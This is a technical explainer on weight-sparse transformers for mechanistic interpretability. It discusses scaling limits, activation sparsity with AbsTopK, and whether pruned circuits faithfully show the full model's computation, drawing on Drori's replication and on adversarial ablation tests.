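Unlike L0, the total parameter count has the same effect here as on circuit size. At a fixed L0, making nodes two-valued generally raises the task loss less in wider models, although this trend is also noisy.

A tight limit on connections may encourage graded activations. If a model has to represent three levels of nesting, one channel with three values needs fewer connections than two channels with two values each. That would explain the effect of L0, but it doesn't obviously explain why greater width helps. Lowering L0 can reduce the number of edges a person has to follow while leaving more to explain about the nodes they connect. Only increasing the total parameter count improved both measures.

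### Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights

The sweeps suggest raising L0 to make the model more capable and raising the total parameter count to keep the circuits small. So far this has worked only up to a point. Gao and colleagues report that preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and the largest L0 in their published grid is 14.8 million. A year after their paper appeared, Barez and colleagues still describe the problem as open.

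Gao and colleagues don't publish results for the larger models they found disappointing, so it is unclear whether circuits grow steadily with L0 or deteriorate suddenly at some size. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from training rather than the approach itself. For example, their training leaves many neurons dead, and dead neurons add to the total parameter count without adding capacity.

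A rough calculation shows that widening a model to keep it readable takes much more compute as the number of nonzero weights (L0) grows. Suppose a model stays readable as long as each neuron has about 20 inputs. An 8-layer model of width 2,048 then has about 4 million nonzero weights out of 400 million. To have ten times as many nonzero weights with the same 20 inputs per neuron, the model needs ten times as many neurons. It therefore has to be ten times as wide, which increases the total parameter count a hundredfold, to 40 billion. In general, the total has to grow with the square of L0, and training compute grows with the total.

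Using ten times as many layers of the original width would also give ten times as many nonzero weights, with only 4 billion total parameters. But all the layers share the same 2,048 residual channels, so each channel would have ten times as many neurons reading from it and writing to it. The published sweep changed only the width, so it gives no evidence about whether circuits stay small in deeper models.

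The limit on L0 matters more if the scaling laws correctly predict the effect of width. If added width can substitute for at most a 3.65-fold increase in L0, a model with 30 million nonzero weights could at best match a dense model with about 110 million parameters. This estimate extrapolates from a formula fitted to other models and data, and the true ceiling may be higher for OpenAI's method. Still, if width can substitute for only a few-fold increase in L0, a much more capable sparse model will need many more nonzero weights.

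Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to get past the limit. One is to make the models much wider. Their models have thousands of channels, while the sparse autoencoders used to interpret dense models often have millions of features. A model that wide might no longer need to spread concepts over shared nodes. The other is to combine sparse weights with a mixture of experts, so that each token uses only some of the nonzero weights. They expect this could allow a larger L0 without a return to superposition, by analogy with their finding that sparse weights let a model have more active nodes before those nodes start to mix concepts.

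## When does more activation sparsity stop helping?

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers with fewer and fewer nonzero activations while keeping L0 and the total parameter count fixed. At first this improved the capability-interpretability frontier, but eventually the models became both less capable and less interpretable than those with more nonzero activations. They don't say where this change occurs, and there is little reason to expect it to occur at the same point in every model.

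### What AbsTopK does

AbsTopK keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes in a vector and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it turns

(0.4, −1.9, 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 1.2, −0.7, 0.2)

into

(0, −1.9, 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0)

Keeping two values out of eight matches the one in four that Gao and colleagues usually keep. An ordinary top-k step picks the largest signed values, so it would keep 1.2 and 0.9 and drop −1.9. That would be a problem for the string circuit, which represents a single quotation mark as a negative value.

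AbsTopK selects activations separately for each token, so the cut-off varies. In the example, 0.9 is too small to be kept, but it would be kept on a token where the other values were smaller in magnitude. Whether a node is active therefore depends partly on nodes it isn't connected to, and a circuit diagram doesn't show this dependence.

Each attention or MLP block applies AbsTopK after reading from the residual stream, in the middle of its computation, and before writing its result back. In a model of width 2,048 whose attention heads together are as wide as the residual stream, the usual setting gives these numbers for each token:

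| Where AbsTopK acts | Values | Nonzero values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Each read from the residual stream | 2,048 | 512 |
| Queries, keys and values, each separately | 2,048 each | 512 each |
| MLP neurons | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Each write to the residual stream | 2,048 | 512 |

Any number of channels in the residual stream can be nonzero. An 8-layer model has 16 blocks, and each can write to a different quarter of the channels. If each block wrote to a random quarter, only about 1 percent of channels (0.75 to the power of 16) would never be written to. A block reads at most 512 channels at a time, but the others keep their values, and a later block may still read them.

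### The sweep and the reversal

Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against circuit size. Each line shows models that differ only in activation sparsity, with the number of nonzero weights (L0) and total parameter count fixed. Increasing activation sparsity helps at first, but then the models become Pareto dominated.

The sweep is coarse, judging by the models in OpenAI's code repository. Their names give the width, the L0 and the fraction of activations allowed to be nonzero. The fractions are 1 (no limit), 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and about 1/16, so even a clear result would locate the turning point only to within a factor of about two.

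There may also be two turning points, one for loss and one for circuit size, as in this invented example:

| Fraction allowed to be nonzero | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 2,000 edges |
| 1/2 | 1.19 | 1,400 edges |
| 1/4 | 1.21 | 1,100 edges |
| 1/8 | 1.26 | 1,200 edges |
| 1/16 | 1.34 | 1,700 edges |

The loss is lowest at 1/2 and the circuits are smallest at 1/4, so choosing between these two models means trading loss against circuit size. On both measures, the model with no limit is worse than the one at 1/2, and the two sparsest models are worse than the one at 1/4. The best setting can therefore be a range instead of a single fraction, and "too sparse" means sparser than that range.

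Beyond a certain point, more activation sparsity raises the loss and makes the circuits larger. The higher loss is unsurprising because the model can use fewer activations, but the larger circuits are surprising because circuits shrink when L0 falls. Any explanation of the reversal has to account for both measures.

Gao and colleagues describe their usual setting, in which one in four activations is nonzero, as mild. They don't present it as the optimum, and the reversal isn't evidence that it would be optimal for models of other sizes.

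### Sparse weights make activations sparser too

A model can have sparse activations without a strict limit on them. Gao and colleagues found that the final residual stream vector became sparser as they lowered L0 or raised the total parameter count. They couldn't simply count zeros, because residual channels are rarely exactly zero, so they measured kurtosis:

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

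Here x is a value and μ is the average. The fourth power gives extreme values much more weight, so kurtosis is high when a few values are large and the rest are close to the average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a fraction p of the values are 1 or −1 in equal numbers and the rest are zero, the kurtosis is p/p², or 1/p. It is 4 if one value in four is nonzero and 50 if one in fifty is.

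The colour scale on Gao and colleagues' chart shows the logarithm of the average kurtosis, from about 2.25 to 4.25. If the logarithm is natural, the kurtosis ranges from about 9 to 70. In the simple case above, that would mean going from one nonzero channel in 9 to one in 70.

Real vectors aren't that simple, and a single huge value can also produce a high kurtosis. A vector with 2,047 values of 1 or −1 and one value of 20 has a kurtosis of about 55, even though none of its values is close to zero. The measurement also covers only the final residual stream, which the model uses to score the next token. The measurement is therefore decent evidence that sparse weights concentrate activity in fewer channels, but weaker evidence that most nodes throughout the model are close to zero.

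A plausible explanation is that when few neurons write to a channel, they are often all inactive at once, which leaves the channel near zero. If each neuron is active on a quarter of tokens, independently of the others, a channel with 20 neurons writing to it gets no input on 0.3 percent of tokens, while a channel with two gets none on 56 percent. Lowering L0 and widening the model both reduce the number of neurons per channel, which would explain why both raised kurtosis.

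Gao and colleagues also report that sparse weights let them use a larger activation L0 (more active nodes per token) before nodes start responding to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder keeps concepts separate mainly by limiting the number of active features. According to a listener's notes on a talk about the paper by Gao and colleagues, the autoencoder stops being a bottleneck if that limit is raised too far. A weight-sparse transformer also limits connections, which discourages mixing because a node that mixes two concepts usually needs extra connections.

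However, the paper cites the same plot of loss against circuit size for this claim, and that plot doesn't measure how many meanings a node has. It offers some support, because small circuits would be hard to get if most nodes mixed many meanings. A direct test would compare what nodes respond to in sparse-weight and dense-weight models with the same activation L0.

### Is there too little information per token?

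Gao and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one could be right.

The simplest explanation is that the model has to discard information it needs. Attention may be especially vulnerable, because a channel contributes to the match between a query and a key only if it is nonzero in both. In a head with 16 channels, keeping a random quarter of the channels in each leaves an average of one shared channel (16 × 1/4 × 1/4). Keeping a sixteenth leaves an average of 0.06, so most query-key pairs would share no nonzero channels. Training can teach queries and keys to keep the same important channels, but this gets harder as fewer channels are kept.

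This could also make circuits larger. The pruning algorithm has to reach the same task loss of 0.15 for every model, so a circuit may need more nodes if each one carries less of the necessary information.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, provide evidence about the loss. They trained models with dense weights on about 20 billion tokens of web text and let each layer pass on only 64 nonzero values per token, except for the last two layers, which they left dense. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the results convert directly:

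| Width | Layers | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, 64 active values | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The restriction hurts performance more as the number of restricted layers grows. At width 1,024, going from 16 to 24 layers clearly helps the ordinary model but barely helps the restricted one, as expected if 64 values are too few to carry everything the extra layers could use.

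With the restriction, the largest model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, falls from 64 to 33 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent. Accuracy on some other tests hardly changes, but several of those scores were already close to guessing. These results make it hard to accept Takahashi and colleagues' conclusion that the restriction doesn't materially degrade performance.

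Keeping 64 values active means keeping 6.3 percent of them at width 1,024 and only 3.1 percent at width 2,048, yet this raises the loss no more at the larger width. The number of active values may therefore matter more than the fraction. If so, a fixed fraction such as 1/8 restricts a wide weight-sparse model less than a narrow one, and the point where more activation sparsity stops helping should come at a smaller fraction as models get wider.

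Research on ordinary trained models has found something similar. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models generally keep their performance with a smaller share of their activations, and that the sparsity a model can tolerate also varies with the task. If that holds for weight-sparse models too, an activation limit that is harmless for closing a string could be too strict for tracking a variable.

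Neither study's results transfer directly. Takahashi and colleagues restrict the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues leave free, so the same activation sparsity should hurt performance more in the Takahashi models. The work on trained models measures performance but not circuit size or readability.

### Do features become too narrow, or mixed?

A strict limit on nonzero activations could also change what the nodes represent. Some concepts, such as being inside a string, are relevant to a large share of tokens, and the bracket circuit needs a key that stays the same at every token. A node that is always active uses up one of the allowed nonzero activations at every token. In a model with 128 heads and 2,048 key channels, a limit of 1/16 allows 128 nonzero key channels per token, or one per head on average. If every head needed one constant key channel, no other key channels could be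 active.

With more activation sparsity, the model might replace a broad concept with several narrow ones, such as "inside a string after print" and "inside a string in a list", each active less often. The listener's notes on Gao's talk describe this problem in wide sparse autoencoders, where features break into pieces that no longer make sense. They add that some features are naturally sparser than others, which a uniform limit doesn't account for. Gao and colleagues use one circuit for all of a task's prompts, so the circuit would have to grow to include every piece.

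Takahashi and colleagues found that units become more selective. They calculated how widely each unit's activity spreads over the vocabulary, on a scale where about 10.4 means an equal response to every token. The ordinary 24-layer models scored around 9.4 in the first layers, while the restricted models scored between 6 and 7 in every layer except the two dense ones at the end. With active values fixed at 64, the wider model was even more selective. But a selective unit isn't necessarily too narrow, and the researchers didn't test when selectivity stops being useful.

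Research on sparse autoencoders suggests a different failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an autoencoder with too few active features tends to mix concepts that occur together. They used artificial data so they could check the learned features against the true ones. In one experiment, an average of two of the five true features were active at a time, and one feature tended to occur with the other four. An autoencoder with an activation L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, it mixed a component of that one feature into each of the other four, even though training started from the correct solution.

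A small invented example shows why an autoencoder might mix two concepts in one feature. Suppose it can use only one feature at a time, concepts A and B each have strength 1, and B is present in 60 percent of the cases where A is. A pure A feature misses B whenever both are present, so its average squared error across the cases with A is 0.6. If the feature also adds 0.6 of B every time, the average error falls to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The mixed feature therefore reconstructs the data better, although it is harder to understand.

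In a larger experiment with 50 features, where the right activation L0 was 11, training with a limit of 5 gave an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct features aren't a local optimum, so gradient descent moves away from them.

This counts against the assumption that more activation sparsity always means cleaner features, but it doesn't rule out splitting concepts across units. The autoencoder in the five-feature experiment had as many units as features, so it had no spare units for splitting. A wide transformer has spare units, so it could split some concepts and mix others. Mixing would also enlarge circuits, because they would need other nodes to cancel the unwanted concepts.

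Too high a limit also caused mixing, but at an activation L0 of 18 the autoencoder still learned many features correctly, whereas at 5 every feature was affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the true features, and used it to estimate the best limit for Gemma-2-2b, a language model from Google. The estimate matched the limit at which small sets of features best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active features.

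If weight-sparse transformers behave like autoencoders, it is safer to allow slightly too many active nodes than slightly too few. The analogy is imperfect because an autoencoder has to reproduce existing activations, whereas a transformer learns what to represent. Sparse weights also make it harder to mix features, so mixing might become a problem only at higher activation sparsity.

### Are sparse weights already doing the work?

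More activation sparsity may stop helping because sparse weights already provide much of its benefit. The kurtosis result suggests some overlap, since sparser weights led to sparser activations with the definition of a node unchanged.

Activation sparsity and weight sparsity constrain different things. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes features that are active only occasionally from features that have few connections. If we treat neurons and residual channels as the features, sparse weights guarantee few connections but not occasional activity.

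*Self-Ablating Transformers* is evidence that one kind of sparsity can increase while another decreases. It trained small models on simple stories and allowed only k neurons and attention units to stay active. This produced more localised circuits and more specialised neurons without hurting language modelling, but it reduced overall sparsity. So limiting activations can make a model easier to interpret even when its weights aren't limited and it becomes less sparse by another measure.

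Overlap would explain why more activation sparsity stops helping, but not why models then get worse. For that, the extra restriction would also have to do harm, such as by losing information. This combined explanation can be tested. If it is right, models with a lower L0 should reach their turning point while a larger share of nodes is still active, because they have less to gain from the limit.

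### Does training get harder?

A good model might exist under a strict activation limit, but training might fail to find it. When AbsTopK drops a value, it normally gets no gradient for that token. A weight from a residual channel to a neuron therefore gets a gradient from a token only if AbsTopK keeps both the channel and the neuron. If AbsTopK kept a quarter of each at random, this would happen on 1 in 16 tokens, and if it kept 1/16 of each, on 1 in 256.

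This could be especially harmful when most weights are zero. A zeroed weight needs large updates to become nonzero again, and with fewer tokens contributing to those updates, useful connections may never return. Gao and colleagues already find many dead neurons at their usual settings, although they don't attribute them to activation sparsity.

There is fairly good evidence that training is part of the problem in other models. Takahashi and colleagues found that introducing the limit gradually greatly improved training. They calculate:

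output = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (f(x) with only the top k values kept)

Here f(x) is the vector of activations before the limit. The factor α falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20 percent of training, so the values outside the top k gradually shrink to zero.

The starting point mattered in the autoencoder experiments too. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the activation L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training, the autoencoder learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many features stayed wrong even after L0 reached 11. Apparently, a model that starts out too restricted can learn bad features that are hard to unlearn. Gao and colleagues describe gradually lowering the number of nonzero weights, but don't mention doing the same for activations.

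The best training settings may also change with the limit. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, the best learning rate and batch size depend on how much of the model is active, and that parameter counts, training tokens and compute don't fully account for the differences. Mixture-of-experts sparsity is coarser, but the result shows how a sweep with fixed settings can make the sparsest models look worse than they are. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every experiment, which removes the most obvious version of this problem, but they don't report doing the same for batch size.

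Lost information is the best-supported explanation for the higher loss, because Takahashi and colleagues found that performance clearly worsened as they restricted more layers. It is still unclear why the circuits also stop improving. Mixed features are a plausible reason, but nobody has shown that they appear in a weight-sparse transformer when its activation limit is too strict.

### How to find the turning point

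Researchers could make a first estimate without new training, because OpenAI has released the weights of all the models in the paper. They could plot loss and circuit size against the activation fraction separately for each L0 and width. If the minimum falls at the same fraction on every curve, that fraction may be a useful general setting.

A proper test would need finer steps and repeated runs. For example, researchers could train 189 models, covering seven fractions between 1/2 and 1/16, three values of L0 and three widths, with three random starts for each combination. Each setting would need its own learning rate and batch size. Measuring the models' circuits with the full search that Gao and colleagues ran for each model and task would take almost a million pruning runs, so a smaller grid around the estimated turning point would be more realistic.

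Researchers should vary the width once with the fraction of active nodes fixed and once with their number fixed. If the turning point stays at about the same number of active nodes, the amount of information per token probably determines it. If it moves towards more active nodes as the number of nonzero weights (L0) falls, that would support the idea that sparse weights already provide part of the benefit of activation sparsity.

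Two further changes would help separate the explanations. The first is to find where the damage occurs by applying the strict limit only to the residual reads and writes, only to the neurons, or only to the queries and keys. The second is to train a model under a limit of 1/16, then relax it to 1/4 for the last part of training. If the model recovered quickly, that would suggest its main problem was having too few nonzero activations. If it stayed worse than a model trained at 1/4 throughout, it had probably learned bad features or connections, as the autoencoders did.

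Circuit size shouldn't be the only measure of interpretability in this experiment, because the effect of the method used to remove nodes may depend on activation sparsity. Mean ablation and zero ablation usually have almost the same effect on a node that is rarely active, but their effects can differ a lot for a node that is active most of the time. This difference could account for part of an apparent turning point, so researchers should measure circuits with both methods.

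They would also need to measure whether nodes and weights keep a single meaning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method that uses a language model to study individual weights across the full training distribution. Applying it at each activation fraction would show whether individual weights become harder to understand at the point where the circuits stop shrinking.

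## Do the small circuits show what the full model computes?

A circuit can perform a task well and still work differently from the model it came from. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it shows the computation the full model performs. When Gao and colleagues removed their circuits from the models, performance collapsed, which suggests that the circuits contain important parts of the computation. But Drori found in a replication that the same kind of pruning can produce small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model.

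### Keeping the circuit and deleting it

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, Gao and colleagues keep its nodes and freeze every other node at its average activation (mean ablation). The published circuits pass this test more or less by construction, because the pruning algorithm searches for circuits that reach the target loss.

To test whether a circuit is necessary, they mean-ablate its nodes and leave the rest of the network intact. This severely damages performance on the task, even though the circuit is a tiny fraction of the model. Removing a larger circuit, which performs the task better on its own, does slightly more damage.

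The necessity test is the more informative of the two because pruning doesn't optimise for it. If the search found a circuit that the full model didn't use, deleting it should do little harm. However, the test can't show that the circuit contains everything important. For example, if a string circuit included the channel for the type of quotation mark but left out the key that determines where the attention head attends, deleting that channel would still badly impair the full model. The circuit would therefore pass the test even though half of the mechanism was missing.

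### Causal scrubbing

For a stricter standard, Gao and colleagues turn to causal scrubbing, a method from 2022 that treats an explanation as a set of predictions about which changes to a network should make no difference. It has two conditions:

1. If the explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, swapping them must not affect performance. If any positive value in a channel just means "double quote", then replacing 0.8 with 1.3 from another double-quoted string should change nothing.
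2. If the explanation calls a node irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the pretraining data must not affect performance.

They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. When they restricted each node to two values, they found that the first condition holds for some tasks but not others. The second condition is stricter than mean ablation, which uses only one replacement value per node. In early experiments, they found it much harder to satisfy, even on its own.

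A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a circuit scores the right answer 2 points above the wrong one, and each of 400 supposedly irrelevant nodes moves this margin up or down by about 0.1, depending on the input. Mean ablation removes this variation, so the margin stays at 2. If each node gets a separate random value instead, the combined shift is typically about 0.1 × √400, or 2, and the circuit gives the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. These errors could mean that the circuit leaves out part of the mechanism, or that many tiny effects cancel in normal use but not when each node's value is random.

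Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation does little harm. Freezing many nodes at their averages can put the network into a state it never enters in normal use, but they expect this to hurt a circuit much more often than it helps, so any error should make circuits look too large. That expectation is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but the pruning algorithm searches for combinations of nodes that give a low loss, so it can find the rare ones for which the unusual state helps.

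### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori of Anthropic's fellowship programme published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The study uses three weight-sparse models and one dense model. Each has two layers and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. The sparse models are 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide, and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights are nonzero. The dense model is 128 channels wide.

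Drori tested three language tasks:

| Task | Example | What the model has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | when leo ran to the beach, *he* | "he" or "she", to match the name |
| Indirect object | when leo went to the shop, mia urged *him* | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
| Question marks | why do you want that key*?* | a question mark or a full stop |

The sparse models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's, except for one model on the question-mark task.

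The circuits also looked readable. In the question-mark circuit, one attention head gives more weight to earlier tokens, and its value is positive on question words such as "do" and negative on pronouns. "Do you" therefore produces a positive signal and "you do" a negative one. This supports the OpenAI results, but Drori then compared the circuits with the full models and found four kinds of mismatch.

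### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving these meaningless answers a probability above 95 percent. The real pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

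A two-layer model of width 1,024 has about 22,500 nodes if its layers have the same proportions as OpenAI's, so a search for a 30-node circuit can choose from roughly 10⁹⁸ different sets of nodes. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

A commenter replied that anyone who searches through enough random pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that a screw's shape is still informative about its purpose. The node counts give this some support, because the task the model had learned needed a circuit of only 10 nodes, while the one it hadn't learned needed 30. But a low loss is weak evidence without a comparison. A circuit for a real task is more convincing if nonsense tasks of the same form need much larger circuits.

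### Missing attention and changed roles

In the full model, the attention head used in Drori's pronoun circuit attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average over all tokens carries information only about the name. A reader of the circuit diagram would wrongly conclude that the full model averages over the sentence.

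Some real circuits do average in this way, including the OpenAI bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. A diagram without query and key nodes looks the same whether the full model averages or ablation only makes it appear to, so only a check against the full model can distinguish the two. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation wouldn't necessarily prevent the error, because a head whose queries and keys are all frozen at their averages also attends equally to every token.

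Individual nodes can change too. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 | shows the gender of the first name | doesn't depend on the first name at the last token |
| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 | negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | doesn't separate questions from statements at the end of the sentence |

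The first example is the least serious. If the node is near zero for female names in the full model and near zero for male names in the circuit, its activation is higher for male names in both, and pruning may only have shifted it down by a constant. In the other two, the node carries information in the circuit that it doesn't carry in the full model, so a label based on the pruned activations would be wrong for the full model.

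### The right answer by the wrong rule

In the indirect-object task, Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people have opposite genders, such as Leo and Mia. Two rules work equally well on these prompts. A circuit can match the pronoun to the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

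The full 3,072-channel model was right on 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had only the wrong rule.

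The full model may use the second name a little, since its accuracy drops by 8 points when the shortcut stops working. In that case, pruning has isolated a minor part of the computation that could be mistaken for the whole. Including same-gender prompts would probably fix the problem on this task, but only because Drori already knew which shortcut to look for. The OpenAI string task allows fewer shortcuts because its paired prompts differ only in the opening quotation mark.

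The disagreement between runs is also a problem. A researcher who pruned only once could have found either rule, depending on the random start, and the task loss would have looked fine in either case.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Pruning turns off most of the nodes that write to the residual stream, which makes the residual vector smaller. The last normalisation step, just before the final scores, then divides by a smaller number. Drori confirmed that the vector shrinks, and suggests that a few nodes can then have the effect of many.

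Here is an example with invented numbers, where "signal" means the total that the nodes write in favour of the right answer:

| | Signal | Size of the whole vector | Signal after normalisation | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 20 nodes | 10 | 5 | 2 | 88% |
| Circuit, 2 nodes | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Circuit, divisor frozen at 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 55% |

The circuit has a tenth of the nodes and a tenth of the signal, but normalisation restores the signal to full strength. To prevent this, Drori ran the full model first, saved the numbers that each normalisation step divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

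Freezing the divisors didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved their performance on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but made it worse in the model with 1,024 channels, which surprised Drori. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice would have affected all 100 runs.

Freezing normalisation doesn't remove all amplification, because Gao and colleagues also fit a scale to each circuit's final scores. Multiplying the last row's 0.2 by ten would bring the probability back to 88 percent, so a strict test should fix that scale as well.

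### Zero ablation and the limits of the criticism

Drori's circuits mostly come from zero ablation and OpenAI's from mean ablation, so some of the mismatches may be less common in the OpenAI models. Drori chose the method that gave smaller circuits, and concludes from this that improving the trade-off between circuit size and task loss can produce appealing but misleading explanations. The same caution applies to Li and Janson's loss-minimising constants.

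Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, one attention head in a dense model appeared to drive a particular feature under zero ablation, but the effect disappeared under mean ablation. The explanation given there is that no head had ever output exactly zero, so zeroing this one had unpredictable effects on later layers. A second feature fell by about 30 percent under both methods, so the conclusion about that feature is more reliable.

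Zero activations are more common in a weight-sparse transformer because AbsTopK sets most activations to zero on every token. Setting one more node to zero is therefore a small change, but setting nearly all of them to zero at once is still very different from how the model normally runs.

Mean ablation is also ambiguous, because the average depends on the data. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ and shows that the faithfulness scores of three published circuits are highly sensitive to such details. Calling a circuit faithful therefore means little without stating the method.

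Drori also tried to measure completeness directly, ranking the full model's nodes by how much the task loss rises when each is ablated and counting how many of the top 20 or so are in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep later activations in their usual range, as a constant would. If so, leaving them out may not hide much of the algorithm.

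Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but makes no claim in the post about whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* supports this distinction. It studies single weights in OpenAI's and Drori's models without pruning the models for a task, and still finds more explainable weights in the sparse models than in dense ones.

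### Letting an adversary choose

One reply to Drori's post reports similar problems in another kind of circuit and suggests a cause. When a researcher switches off thousands of nodes at once, some of them may matter a great deal but cancel each other out. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a margin of 2. Outside the circuit, node A lowers the margin by 3 and node B raises it by 3:

| Outside nodes left on | Margin | Probability of the right answer |
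|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 88% |
| Neither | 2 | 88% |
| Only B | 5 | 99% |
| Only A | −1 | 27% |

The usual test compares only the first two rows, so both nodes look irrelevant. The commenter proposes switching off random subsets of the outside nodes, or using an adversarial optimisation procedure to find the subset that gives the highest loss. Here that procedure would leave A on and switch B off, so a circuit could pass only if it included B. According to the commenter, this also removes the need to freeze normalisation.

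An adversary with too much freedom could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group therefore limits it to one combination per batch of inputs, so it can't tailor the damage to each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this kind of test to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. Then they looked for the pieces the model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning left 6 pieces without an adversary and 150 with one.

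| How they treated the other pieces | Probability of "her", 6 pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Masked at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Masked by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Only the adversary showed how much the small circuit was missing here, and the circuit did even better under random masking. The larger circuit did far better against the adversary but still fell short of the full model, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard it as complete either.

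The small circuit's six pieces correspond almost exactly to the two strongest paths in the larger circuit. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other detects that a pronoun is likely after "lost". The small circuit also works on "The lady lost". But it omits, among other things, the parts that hold back competing predictions. It is also more confident than the full model, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. The OpenAI pruning objective has the same weakness, since it rewards a circuit for getting the answer right rather than for matching the full model's probabilities.

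In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say the result casts some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, including those that simply switch off as many nodes as possible. The OpenAI algorithm fits that description. However, the example comes from a dense model with different units, and weight-sparse models may have fewer hidden cancellations because their nodes have fewer connections. There seems to be no published adversarial test of a weight-sparse transformer.

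Explanations that don't rely on this kind of pruning can be unfaithful too. Drori expected diagrams built from transcoders to be more faithful, because pruning them doesn't directly optimise task loss. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts.

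### What this does to the frontier

The criticism doesn't affect the pretraining losses on the capability-interpretability frontier, but every circuit size comes from the pruning method in question. If a stricter method made all circuits ten times larger, the models would keep their order. The order changes only if some models' circuits grow much more than others', as in this invented example:

| Model | Edges with mean ablation | Growth under a stricter test | Edges after the test |
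|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sparse model | 2,000 | 3 times | 6,000 |
| Wide sparse model | 1,000 | 8 times | 8,000 |
| Dense model | 16,000 | 3 times | 48,000 |

The wide model drops behind the narrow one, while the dense model stays last. A wider model has more nodes, so pruning has more combinations to search and more chances to find a small circuit that the full model doesn't use. The wider model's circuits could then look smaller even if the model were no easier to understand.

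Bias in measured circuit size is less likely to overturn the comparison between sparse and dense models than comparisons among sparse models. The sparse model's circuits have one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, so they would have to grow by a factor 16 times larger to erase the advantage. Circuit sizes across the OpenAI grid of sparse models vary only about eightfold, so a smaller bias could reorder them.

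Yan and colleagues provide some indirect support for the advantage of sparse connections. Their selection method has less freedom because it ranks units by attribution on one set of prompts and tests sufficiency and necessity on another, without searching for combinations of units that happen to work together. They approximate a dense model's weight matrices by products of sparse ones, and these reach the same targets with fewer edges than the alternatives. Exact factorisations into dense matrices don't explain the advantage, which suggests that the sparse connections do. But they test rewritten dense models, so their result can't show how weight-sparse transformers rank among themselves.

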